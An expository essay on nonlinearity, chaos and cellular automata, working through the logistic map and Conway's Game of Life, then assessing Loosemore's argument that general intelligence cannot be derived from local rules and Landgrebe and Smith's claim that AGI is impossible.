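# Nonlinearity, the edge of chaos and the design of intelligent systems

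## The question and the ideas it rests on

A complex adaptive system is a collection of many interacting units that change in response to one another and to their surroundings. The Santa Fe Institute, which studies such systems, gives living organisms, the nervous system, the immune system and the economy as examples in its glossary entry *complex adaptive system*. Even if each unit follows simple rules, the whole may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. This raises a practical question for people who want to build intelligent machines. If the parts of a system interact nonlinearly and adapt, can a designer work out mathematically what the whole will do, or must the designer build it, run it and watch?

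The analytic method works out a system's behavior from its rules, and doubts about its reach are as old as the field. In a primer on the subject, the computer scientist John Holland grouped artificial intelligence with economics, genetics and ecology. He wrote in *Complex Adaptive Systems* that in all of these fields a system must keep adapting to an environment that keeps producing novelty, and that traditional mathematics "seems to offer few tools" for a theory. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) specified that tools built on fixed points and attractors, the states that a system settles into and then keeps, are of limited help. He still wanted a theory, but proposed changing the methods and relying more on computer models.

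In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) found no concise definition of a complex system that all disciplines accept, and they argue that some of the features scientists usually list are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. The claim that complex systems in general defy analysis is therefore hard to test until someone specifies a system and a property of it to derive.

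### Nonlinearity and chaos

A system is linear if its response to two influences together is the sum of its responses to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates this with a stereo. At low volume, two turns of the knob add twice as much sound as one. At high volume, the sound distorts and is no longer proportional to the turn, so the response is nonlinear. Linearity is useful because a mathematician can cut a linear problem into pieces, solve each piece and add up the answers. This method fails for a nonlinear system because the pieces affect one another. Nonlinear systems are defined only by their lack of linearity, and they range from a swinging pendulum to a national economy, so knowing that a system is nonlinear gives very little idea of how hard it is to analyse.

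Chaos, a narrower notion, is deterministic, bounded behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. "Deterministic" means that the same state always leads to the same future, so nothing in chaos depends on chance. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. If two copies of a system start a very small distance d apart, their distance after n steps is roughly d·e^(λn), so they separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative.

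Chaos requires a system's states to stay bounded as well as to separate exponentially. A debt that grows by 10 per cent each year meets only the second condition. A mistake of one pound in the opening balance also grows by 10 per cent each year, which is exponential growth with a positive exponent, but the debt is linear and easy to forecast. In a chaotic system, nearby states separate (stretching) but keep returning to the same limited range, where they mix (folding). At least among the everyday systems that classical physics describes, only nonlinear ones can do this.

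Specialists still disagree over a precise definition of chaos. Scientists mostly test for the positive exponent, while many mathematicians prefer Robert Devaney's definition, which requires, among other things, a path from any region of the system's range to any other. Every definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews has counterexamples. Strictly speaking, the exponent also applies only to infinitely small errors over infinite time, which no measured system provides. These disputes don't affect the example that follows.

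### A worked example: the logistic map

The logistic map is a one-line model of a population. Let x be the population as a share of the largest possible one, so that x lies between 0 and 1. Next year's value is

x′ = r·x(1 − x),

where the factor x stands for breeding, the factor (1 − x) for crowding, and r is a fixed setting. Take r = 4. A population of 0.1 becomes 0.36, then 0.9216, then about 0.289, 0.822 and 0.585. The map is plainly nonlinear: an input of 0.4 gives 0.96, and doubling the input to 0.8 gives 0.64.

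The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small errors grow. Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the curve, 4(1 − 2x). Near 0 or 1 the slope has a size of about 4, so errors roughly quadruple. Near one half the slope is close to zero, so errors shrink. The exponent is the average of the logarithms of these factors' sizes along the path. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that this average is ln 2, about 0.693, for all but a countable set of starting points. His proof relabels the values of x so that the curve becomes a tent made of two straight lines, with slopes 2 and −2. The relabelling leaves the exponent unchanged, and on the tent every small error doubles at each step.

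Errors in the original map therefore double on average. An error of one part in ten billion fills the whole range after about 33 steps, because 2³³ is close to ten billion. In a short program, the mathematician Jean-Luc Thiffeault starts two copies that far apart, at 0.1 and 0.1 + 10⁻¹⁰, and plots the growing gap against the predicted doubling. Each extra decimal digit of precision in the starting value adds only a little over three steps, so cutting the initial error a further millionfold, to 10⁻¹⁶, extends the prediction horizon from 33 steps to 53, the figure that Knill gives.

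And yet the map has an exact solution. Write the starting value as x₀ = sin²θ, which is possible for any number between 0 and 1. Then

x₁ = 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ).

Each further step doubles the angle again, so

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ).

Weisstein's *Logistic Map--r=4* gives the same solution in terms of cosines. Anyone who knows θ exactly can jump to step one million without calculating the steps in between. This doesn't work with only an approximate θ, because the factor 2ⁿ also multiplies the error in the angle. The formula shows both ingredients of chaos, because doubling stretches the angle and the sine folds the result back between 0 and 1.

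The long-run statistics are exact too. For almost every starting point, the share of time that the population spends near a value x follows the density

ρ(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x))).

This curve is high at both ends and lowest in the middle. It is symmetric about 1/2, so the long-run mean is 1/2. The density implies that the population spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. Thiffeault checks the curve by drawing 20,000 starting points uniformly at random from the range and running each for 50 steps. The resulting histogram matches the formula. By step 50, ten-digit data are useless for forecasting any single run, but the distribution of all the runs is still known to high accuracy.

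Lowering r to 2 gives a map that is equally nonlinear but not chaotic. Its solution, which follows from Weisstein's *Logistic Map--r=2*, is xₙ = ½[1 − (1 − 2x₀)^(2ⁿ)]. Starting from 0.4, the population moves to 0.48, 0.4992 and 0.49999872. It approaches one half from any start strictly between 0 and 1, so errors in the starting value die out.

### Cellular automata and the limits of calculation

The logistic map has one variable, whereas the systems in dispute have very many. The simplest models with many interacting parts are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each update by the same rule from the states of their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces them with a row of students. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of their two neighbours is wearing one today. If only the student in the middle starts with a hat,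 an intricate pattern of nested triangles appears over successive classes, although nothing in the rule specifies triangles.

The hat pattern is surprising, but that is a weak argument against mathematics. The pattern is Pascal's triangle, in which every number is the sum of the two above it, with the odd numbers marked as hats. We can therefore use a formula to work out whether any given student will wear a hat on any given day.

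A harder case is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. It is played on a square grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies. The rule is nonlinear, since three live neighbours bring a dead cell to life but six do not. It produces blocks that never change, shapes that blink, and the glider, a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

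Conway and his colleagues showed that gliders and similar patterns can serve as the signals and logic gates of a computer, so a large enough Life grid can run any program. Alan Turing had proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. It follows that no general procedure can decide, for every starting pattern in Life, whether it will eventually die out. This is true even though the starting pattern can be known exactly, since each cell is either alive or dead. The limit applies only to a method that would work for all patterns on an unlimited grid. Many individual patterns are easy to decide, such as a lone live cell, which dies at once, or a two-by-two block, which lasts forever.

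Nonlinearity, chaos and mathematical intractability are therefore three different properties. The logistic map at r = 2 is nonlinear but not chaotic. At r = 4 it is chaotic but has an exact solution. The Game of Life is intractable in general, even when its starting state is known exactly. Showing that a system's parts interact nonlinearly is not enough to show that nobody can calculate the outcome, which requires a further argument about that particular system.

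Life also doesn't meet the definition of a complex adaptive system. Its cells interact but never change their rule, so it is complex without being adaptive.

### Critical points and the edge of chaos

A critical point is a setting at which a large system changes from one kind of collective behaviour to another. In iron, the textbook example, each atom acts as a tiny magnet and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat shakes the atoms out of line. The metal can hold a magnetic field of its own only below a critical temperature of about 770 °C, because above it the heat disrupts the alignment. Close to this temperature, aligned patches of every size appear, and a disturbance in one place can have effects very far away.

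The edge of chaos is the boundary in a system's settings between ordered and chaotic behaviour. In the logistic map, as r rises from 2, the population first settles on a single value. At r = 3.3 it alternates between about 0.479 and 0.824. As r rises further, it cycles through four values, then eight, with each doubling taking a smaller increase in r, until chaos sets in near r = 3.57. At that boundary the Lyapunov exponent is zero, so small differences neither grow nor fade exponentially. Even in this simple system, pockets of order reappear beyond the boundary. Knill notes that settings with a negative exponent lie arbitrarily close to every setting, so no interval of r, however narrow, has a positive exponent throughout.

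A critical point need not coincide with the edge of chaos, where small differences begin to grow. In iron, for example, the critical point concerns whether the atoms line up magnetically. In some network models one setting controls both transitions, which helps explain why writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

Interest in the edge comes from the further claim that computation flourishes there, which Christopher Langton developed for cellular automata in 1990. A sceptical note, *The Edge of Chaos*, distinguishes two versions of the claim about living things. The first is that natural selection favours systems near the edge because they adapt and process information best, and the second is that complex systems have some built-in tendency to move towards it. These need different evidence, and finding that a brain or network is near the edge would not decide between them.

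### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple numerical units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative total with zero. Without that function, many layers could compute no more than a single linear layer.

The weights usually start as random numbers. During training, a program runs the network on examples and measures its error as a single number. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. For a large network, it repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers write the rules for the units and for training, but they don't write the weights themselves. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so such a network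 adapts during training and only interacts afterwards. An analysis of one phase may therefore not apply to the other.

### Exact prediction, statistical law and guarantee

People who ask whether mathematics can deal with a system may want an exact prediction of what the system will do, a statistical law that gives averages and distributions, or a guarantee, which is a proven limit on what can happen.

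In the logistic map at r = 4, for example, exact prediction from ten-digit data fails after about 33 steps, but the statistical law holds indefinitely for almost every starting point. The guarantee that x will stay between 0 and 1 holds for every starting point, because x(1 − x) is never larger than 1/4 and so 4x(1 − x) is never larger than 1.

Analysis can also show that a guarantee is impossible. Suppose a manager wants to be sure that the population will never fall below one thousandth of its maximum. The density shows that it falls below that level in about 2 per cent of years. Measuring today's population more accurately will not change this, so the only remedy is to change the system, for instance by lowering r.

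Some guarantees are also possible in the Game of Life, even though its patterns can't be forecast in general. Each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, so we can prove, without knowing what a pattern will do, that it can't spread faster than one cell per step.

Most real systems lack the logistic map's convenient formulas, but people can still obtain useful statistics about them. Weather forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 30 per cent of the runs, they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, because such methods work. That is fair for near and medium-range forecasts, but these methods can't tell us now whether it will rain on one particular afternoon next year.

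Views about intelligent machines differ on which of these products a designer needs and which a designer can get. An insurer can rely on statistical laws, but the designer of a machine that could do great harm in a single failure may need a guarantee, though perhaps not an exact prediction. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005), a post in a mailing-list dispute over how to build safe AI, held that absolute guarantees are impossible for systems of this kind, but treated other indications of good behaviour as "a different matter".

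## The view that overall behaviour cannot be derived from local rules

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that nobody can design an intelligent machine by working out on paper how its parts will produce intelligence. He made the case in September 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and then in *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), a paper for the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can handle the same range of problems as people. He called the obstacle the global-local disconnect, meaning that nobody can derive the regularities in a system's overall behaviour from the rules its units follow.

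Loosemore did not think that AGI was impossible. He thought that most researchers were pursuing it by a method that could not work.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. When many simple units exchange messages, respond to their surroundings and adapt, the system as a whole becomes chaotic, dead or complex.
2. Complex systems show regularities that nobody can derive mathematically from the rules of the units.
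3. Any working general intelligence must contain units of this kind.
4. A designer who starts from the behaviour they want and reasons down to a mechanism will therefore probably fail.

Loosemore (2005), in *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, says researchers have seen the three outcomes whenever somebody put adaptive mechanisms into a system. Dead systems get stuck in one state soon after they start. Most of the others turn chaotic. The complex ones, sometimes described as being on the edge of chaos, are an interesting minority that show order nobody wrote into the rules. Loosemore adds that similar patterns appear in systems with very different rules.

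The claim that overall behaviour cannot be derived from local rules rests partly on a view about what mathematicians can solve. Loosemore called the problems they can solve a "pitiably small corner" of all possible systems, and sided with those who think that many of the rest are impossible to solve, not merely difficult. He reasoned that if mathematicians cannot solve some nonlinear equations, systems of many adapting units must be far worse. Most equations written down at random have no neat solution, but engineers don't choose designs at random and can look for one among the systems that mathematicians can analyse. The argument therefore also needs the premise that none of those systems is intelligent.

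Loosemore held this premise because he thought a general intelligence has to learn. If programmers define every symbol a program uses, they have already connected the symbols to things in the world, and the program doesn't need adaptive machinery. A machine that forms its own concepts has to connect them to its sensor input itself, and Loosemore expected complexity to arise from the adaptive machinery this requires.

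In a 2007 discussion of his paper, Loosemore said that the main question was whether anyone could start from a desired behaviour and find rules that produce it. He gave the example of Isaac Newton, who guessed that gravity weakens with the square of distance and then proved that this law makes planets move in ellipses. Newton could find the law because a short piece of mathematics connects it to the shape of the orbits. If the orbits had instead come from interactions among five million kinds of particle, and only a simulation could reveal their shape, Newton would have had no way to arrive at a hypothesis worth testing.

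### Why he set chaos theory aside

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Loosemore's opponent on the mailing list, had asked for one useful technical result from chaos theory. Loosemore replied that chaos theory "has no relevance to AI" and that he had been talking about something else.

Chaos prevents exact prediction, but a chaotic system's statistics can still be predictable, as they are in the logistic map at r = 4. Loosemore's claim is stronger in one respect, because he said that the regularities of a complex system can't be derived from its local rules, even if its behaviour is orderly and its starting state is known exactly. The logistic map doesn't refute him, since it has only one variable and nothing in it adapts. For the same reason, proofs that chaotic systems are unpredictable don't support him.

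### The Game of Life as a test case

Loosemore's main example was Conway's Game of Life. He said that no function takes the game's rule as input and returns all the regular forms that appear in it, including glider guns, which are patterns that emit an endless stream of gliders.

Some of the regular forms in Life can be derived from its local rule. It follows directly from the rule that a pattern stays the same forever if and only if every live cell has two or three live neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three. A computer can also list the patterns that blink or travel by trying every finite pattern, running each for longer and longer, and recording those that return to their original shape.

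When another member of the list made a similar point, Loosemore replied that simulating and checking is not the same as explaining. Exhaustive search is also infeasible for large patterns. The first glider gun found fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells, which has more than 10⁹⁷ possible patterns. The proof that no general procedure can decide the fate of every Life pattern also supports Loosemore's view.

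Loosemore cared more about the reverse problem, which is whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted and then found a rule that produces them. For small patterns, he could have. A rule of this type specifies whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight, which makes 18 yes-or-no choices. If a designer wants a two-by-two block of live cells to last forever, a live cell with three live neighbours must survive, because each cell in the block has three. Dead cells with zero, one or two live neighbours must stay dead, because those around the block have one or two and those further out have none.

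Suppose the designer also wants a row of three live cells to flip between horizontal and vertical. When the row is horizontal, the middle cell has two live neighbours and must survive, the end cells have one each and must die, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three each and must come alive. Together, the two requirements determine seven of the 18 choices, and all seven match Conway's.

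Conway, however, wanted something less specific than a block. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, reports that he chose the rules "after a long period of experimentation" to meet three aims, including that some starting patterns should appear to grow without limit and that no starting pattern should allow a simple proof that it does. Stanford University's *The Game of Life* quotes a biography in which Conway and his students cover acres of squared paper, rejecting triangular and hexagonal grids and rules with two or even three sexes. This is good evidence for Loosemore's view. Conway and his students tried rules and watched the results because they had no formula for deriving a rule from such general aims, and intelligence is an even more general aim.

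In the 1950s, however, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a cellular automaton by working from the behaviour he wanted down to the local rules. He wanted a universal automaton, one that could carry out any computation. According to Conway, quoted in Plus Magazine, whenever von Neumann wanted an ability, such as sending messages, he gave the cells a few more possible states that provided it, and he ended up with 29. Conway called the result "a real mess", but it worked. This method produced a very complicated rule, whereas Life needs only two states. Neither automaton adapts, so the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to design a learning machine, but von Neumann's success does count against the view that designers can never work from overall behaviour to local rules.

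### The objection to Bayesian designs

In 2005, Loosemore mainly criticised the Bayesian approach to AI, in which a machine represents its beliefs as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that an object is a cup, then receives a camera reading that is three times as likely if the object is a cup as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, from 1:1 to 3:1.

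Loosemore accepted that a rule such as Bayes' rule might approximately describe a good reasoner, but denied that it must also be the mechanism inside one. He compared his opponents to the astronomers who followed Ptolemy and described the planets' paths as combinations of circles. They could fit any new observation by adding another circle, but the planets moved for a completely different reason. Likewise, he said, an infinitely large computer might handle every case by Bayes' rule, but that would not tell us how a real mind works.

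He then argued that a machine with Bayesian units and Bayesian overall behaviour would be an "utter freak". In the adaptive systems that complexity researchers had studied, he wrote, the behaviour of the whole tends to be very different from the mechanisms of the parts. He expected a Bayesian machine to run comfortably for a while on knowledge its programmers had supplied, then gradually seize up. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a flat pattern, which fits in any small area but not over a large one.

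Loosemore put conventional programs in a different class because they don't acquire their own concepts. Otherwise, ordinary computers might seem to be a counterexample, since engineers build them from logic gates and they carry out logic. He gave no weight to proofs that a Bayesian core is predictable unless the design included the machinery for learning and perception. The objection also applies only to designers who use Bayes' rule as a blueprint, whereas Yudkowsky said that he used it to measure how well a mind performs. A designer who does the same doesn't need the parts to resemble the whole.

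Yudkowsky also pressed Loosemore to name one subtlety of real intelligence that Bayesian theory could not handle, but Loosemore refused. He pointed out that Copernicus, too, had no observation that Ptolemy's followers couldn't explain and needed about as many circles as they did, so Copernicus could offer only a simpler picture. The comparison helps Loosemore less than he supposed, because the sun-centred system became far more convincing once Kepler and Newton had used it to make precise predictions. Loosemore dismissed the demand for a predictive equation as a misunderstanding of his point.

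Loosemore (2006) added a caveat when he collected the posts in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*: a full Bayesian AGI need not be complex. He claimed only that there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be, and allowed that he might be wrong.

### The missing ingredient and the remedy

In a later message, Loosemore described how the problem might appear to a team building an AGI. He imagined the concepts in a brain as units that fight one another, fall asleep, produce offspring and become obsessed with what their neighbours are doing. Much of this activity looks sensible from outside, as when two concepts seem to combine into a new one. The engineers in his scenario build a tidy version in which every unit has a precise meaning, and they leave out what looks like noise. But the balance between the fighting units made the original intelligent, so the tidy machine never reaches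 the human level.

Loosemore wrote that perhaps 99 per cent of such a mechanism would make sense to an engineer and 1 per cent would not. Engineers can't deduce the missing part, because its form bears no relation to what it does for the whole system. They would have to search a catalogue of all possible mechanisms, and might find none that could repair their tidy design.

Loosemore made up this illustration, so it is not evidence that brains work this way. It also assumes that the search must be blind. Engineers who train a neural network find weights that nobody derived, without trying every combination, because the measured error guides each adjustment. A mechanism that cannot be derived may therefore still be found. Loosemore could fairly answer that training adjusts only the weights within a structure the engineers have chosen, so it will not supply a missing ingredient that lies outside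 that structure.

His remedy was to make AI more experimental. Instead of spending years on one design, researchers would build and test many systems with different low-level mechanisms and record how each performed as a whole. He called this programme "theoretical psychology". He also advised researchers to stay close to the human mind, because evolution had already done the hard part of the search.

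Loosemore (2013), in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, applied the same reasoning to cognitive science. He argued that the human mind is almost certainly a "partial complex system", and that if researchers look for the best model of each part separately, their models will never combine into a unified theory. He proposed that they instead write "generators", programs with adjustable settings that each produce a large set of models. A shared framework would organise the generators, and researchers would look for models that satisfy one another's constraints. For the framework, he suggested a generalised version of connectionism, which explains the mind by networks of simple units.

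In the 2007 paper he claimed that researchers had tried something similar a few times and quickly got impressive results. This is one of the more useful parts of his case because other people can check it by comparing the results of broad experiments with those of single, carefully reasoned designs over the same period.

### Four warning features

Critics wanted to know how to recognise a system that would resist design. Loosemore answered on his blog in April 2008 by listing four features. Parts have memory if they use stored information about what happened earlier, and they show development if their character changes over time. They have identity if the result of an interaction depends on which individuals meet and not only on their type, as it does with people but not with electrons, which are interchangeable. The fourth is nonlinearity, which he said had to be deep.

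"These four characteristics are enough," he wrote. He told readers to look for a natural or engineered system whose components interact in all four ways, and predicted they would find none that anyone understood. He added that no engineer had ever tried to make such a system produce an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

Ed Porter, a fellow member of an AGI mailing list, thought this was plainly false. His counterexamples included Soar and LIDA, two research systems that each apply one learning architecture to many kinds of problem, and MicroPSI, another design for a general mind. He also cited a language program by Stephen Reed. As Porter understood it, the program recorded new words and phrases, got better at analysing sentences as it read, treated words as individuals within classes, and made yes-or-no decisions at thresholds. His largest example was Google's computing system, which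 stored and kept adapting an enormous index, identified individual users, made nonlinear decisions about word forms, and had been remarkably stable for about a decade.

These examples vary in strength. Porter admitted that at first he could think of no system he was certain had all four features, and that he was guessing about several on his list. He asked other members for help and later wrote that their replies had confirmed his view. Google's system was large and working, but Loosemore had asked for components that interact as individuals. A program that recognises its users is sensitive to identity only in a looser sense, because those users are outside the system. Even so, Porter had found plausible cases of engineers doing what Loosemore said they had never tried.

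According to Porter, Loosemore first claimed that no system with the four features could be designed, then narrowed this to very large AGIs that run on their own for a lifetime. Loosemore denied changing his position and said he had never argued that specialised AI programs could not work. In his view, researchers hid the effects of complexity by "mollycoddling" their programs, for example by running them only briefly or in restricted settings.

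Porter agreed that complexity might become a serious problem in very large machines that organise themselves. He objected that the original statement had no condition about size, and that Loosemore had given no way to estimate where the problem would begin. Both objections are sound, because without a threshold Loosemore could dismiss any working system as too small or too sheltered to count.

### The 2008 exchange over irreducibility

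In March 2008 a blogger responded to the paper with an argument from mathematics. He accepted that analysis can't reveal some properties of systems. He had been reading the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who describes an infinite class of true mathematical facts, of which any formal system can prove only a handful. But the blogger thought that computational irreducibility mattered more for AI. This is the idea that there is no faster way to find the outcome of some processes than to run them.

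He used a planning program as his example. It must search through a great many possibilities to find the best plan. If its designers could predict the answer from the rules, they wouldn't need the program. So irreducibility occurs in AI programs that people design by logic, and the blogger did not see this as a reason to give up the logical approach. A commenter added that programmers had known since Turing that they could not predict in general what programs will do, but had still written programs that work.

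But the blogger conceded that on harder problems a full search takes too long, so the program has to approximate, and that good approximations often don't follow from the description of the problem. An AGI would have to approximate at every step. He concluded that logic can define the task and handle specialised programs, but that builders of an AGI would in practice have to rely on experiment.

Loosemore replied that the blogger had misread him as arguing from the difficulty of tasks such as planning, when his claim was an empirical one about mechanisms. He said that a survey of the systems people call complex would show that their units interact in "tangled and nonlinear" ways. He added that proposals for intelligent machines start to take on the same features once their proponents explain how the machine will develop. He suggested that every workable AGI might depend on a few mechanisms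 that make no sense at the level of thoughts and goals, so that no designer would think of including them.

This reply answers the commenter's point about Turing, because a claim about what usually happens doesn't depend on a theorem about all programs. It also weakens Loosemore's claim that four features are enough to produce complexity, because he admitted to the blogger that no fixed set of features always does so.

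### Which premises are observations

The statement that adaptive systems become chaotic, dead or complex is a report of observations, but Loosemore's posts do not list the systems or count the outcomes. The survey he described to the blogger would not supply this information, because it starts with systems that people already call complex and then looks at their mechanisms. Similarly, a survey of burnt-down houses would find electrical wiring in nearly all of them but would not show how many houses with wiring burn down. A designer needs to know how often systems with tangled mechanisms defy analysis, and Loosemore's survey would miss cases like Porter's examples.

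The premise that nobody can derive the regularities of complex systems is partly proven and partly inferred. For Life, part of it is a theorem. For most other systems, nobody has managed a derivation yet, and Loosemore infers that nobody will. The strength of his claim also varies. In the first post, he writes that the regularities "do not appear to be derivable", but a few paragraphs later he claims that the function that would generate them in Life will never be found. In the 2007 paper, he takes a position between these two, that derivation is virtually impossible.

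The claim that intelligence needs such units is an induction from the human mind and from the failures of AI up to that time. Loosemore held that nobody could prove it even in principle, since the disconnect would block the proof. The weaker claim that a general intelligence must adapt is hard to dispute, but the argument also requires adaptation to bring in regularities that nobody can derive and that the machine can't work without.

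The conclusion is subject to all these uncertainties, and Loosemore sometimes presented it as a matter of risk. He wrote that he was asking how likely it was that intelligent systems are complex, and what would follow if researchers ignored the possibility. Since he thought the danger of failure very high, he advised them to assume the worst. But he also said that nobody would ever be able to tell how large the risk was. An unknown risk is a good reason to put some effort into experimental methods, but a weaker reason to abandon analysis, which might work.

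### Whether the view can be tested

Loosemore told the blogger that if he was right and researchers ignored him, they would "never come across any clear evidence" that he was right. They would start new approaches and abandon them, make progress in narrow areas, and always conclude that the problem needed more work. He said the previous 50 years of AI had looked like this.

Loosemore's theory is not quite untestable. His remark is about what continued failure would show, but a success could count against him. In 2005 he described such a success when he challenged his opponents to build a system that creates new and increasingly abstract concepts, in domains far from its original programming and through contact with a rich environment, without any code that was liable to make it complex. A working system of that kind would refute the premise that intelligence needs complexity.

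The last condition is the problem, because Loosemore had no measure of when code is liable to become complex. He could therefore say that any successful learning machine contained such code and so fitted his premise about intelligence. The dispute would then be about how its designers had found the mechanism. His conclusion would be wrong if they had derived it from the behaviour they wanted, but his remedy would have worked if they had found it by building and testing many versions.

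The 50 years of disappointment are also weaker evidence for his view than he thought, because we would expect slow progress if he was right, but also if computers were too slow or if intelligence was simply a hard problem. In a more informative test, designers would write down what a machine will do before they run it, and explain how they chose its parts. Large trained networks allow a version of this test, because researchers have published predictions about some aspects of their behaviour in advance.

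## The view that complexity makes human-level machine intelligence impossible

Loosemore believed that researchers could find an intelligent machine by experiment, even if they could not derive one on paper. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that anyone could build one by any method. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022), published that August, a few months before ChatGPT was released, they argue that it is mathematically impossible to build artificial general intelligence, or even a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

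### The argument

Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. This is their argument, slightly shortened.

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
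3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. An AGI is therefore impossible.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Landgrebe and Smith compare it with the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. They argue that mathematics alone rules out a solution, whatever data, hardware or brainpower people bring to the problem. One of their examples of such a limit is Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will halt.

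The second premise takes them beyond Loosemore. If building a mind requires a model that predicts it, his experimental method can't work either.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue against the Singularity, a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. At first, such a machine would have to persuade people to help it by pursuing a series of highly complex goals. They say that only an AGI could succeed at that, so there will be no Singularity without AGI.

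### Complex systems and logic systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, which follow strict rules and which engineers can predict almost exactly. Every machine is a logic system in their sense, including a nuclear reactor while it is under control. The solar system is close enough to a logic system for astronomers to treat it as one.

They mark off complex systems by seven properties, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon sets out in a review for Philosophie.ch:

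- The system evolves, gaining and losing elements, and the kinds of element and interaction can change.
- Interactions depend on which kinds of element meet, and an element's function can change over time.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
- The system is non-ergodic, so averaging over its possible states does not tell anyone what path it will take.
- A supply of energy drives it and keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
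- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic.

In a 2024 reply to their critics, the two men said that any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex. That makes the third premise very hard to defend, because some systems with one of the properties are easy to analyse. The chaotic logistic map, for example, has an exact solution.

Non-ergodic systems can be just as simple. Suppose a gambler's money grows by half whenever a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40 per cent whenever it lands tails. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds the average is about 131 times the starting sum. But a gambler who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 keeps only 0.9⁵⁰ of the starting sum, or about half a per cent. The game is non-ergodic because the average is a poor guide to what will happen to one gambler, but two lines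 of arithmetic are enough to calculate both.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these are mathematical inventions with fixed rules, whereas a brain has all seven properties together. Their best point is that if a system keeps developing new kinds of behaviour, records of its past behaviour may not represent what comes next, and a model fitted to those records may fail. This is a real difficulty for anyone who models people or economies, but it doesn't show how badly or how soon a given model will fail.

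Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out a related problem with the definition. He quotes a passage in which the book describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological predictions. If "complex" means this, the third premise is true by definition, and Landgrebe and Smith must show that the brain is complex in this sense. The seven properties don't show this, since a system may have some of them and still be predictable enough to be useful.

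### What counts as an adequate model

The model that engineers supposedly need must be "synoptic and adequate". Landgrebe and Smith define this as a model that would let engineers build AI systems that meet the requirements for emulating intelligence. Simon takes it to mean a model whose predictions are accurate enough for the task. On either reading, adequacy depends on the model's purpose, so anyone who claims that no adequate model is possible must explain how accurate a model has to be for engineers to emulate intelligence.

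The book sets a very high standard for machines that replace people in complex tasks in natural environments. Rapaport quotes its statement that inexact predictions are insufficient for such machines, and a passage that calls for self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. But human drivers can't predict traffic exactly or guarantee that they will never crash. Rapaport suggests accepting a self-driving car if it has fewer serious accidents than people do, a standard for which a statistical law would be enough.

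Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that nobody can model any complex system well enough, not even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, and that nobody has any idea how to emulate such intelligence "at any level of exactness". This is hard to reconcile with their own book, which lists exceptions to the rule that biologists lack predictive models, including models of certain features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body. Living things are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, so useful models of some aspects of complex systems already exist.

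### Whether the impossibility is mathematical

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that the task is very difficult with today's mathematics. Turing proved his result by assuming that a general procedure existed and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey the existing kinds of model, from neural networks to models of evolution, and argue that each falls short. Rapaport objects that such a survey cannot rule out methods that have not been discovered yet.

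Landgrebe and Smith do address the possibility of new mathematics. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. The book adds that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded that such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that nobody in a band of hunter-gatherers could have imagined calculus either. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't support the claim that AGI is impossible, because a perpetual motion machine would break known laws of physics, and Landgrebe and Smith name no law that an AGI would break.

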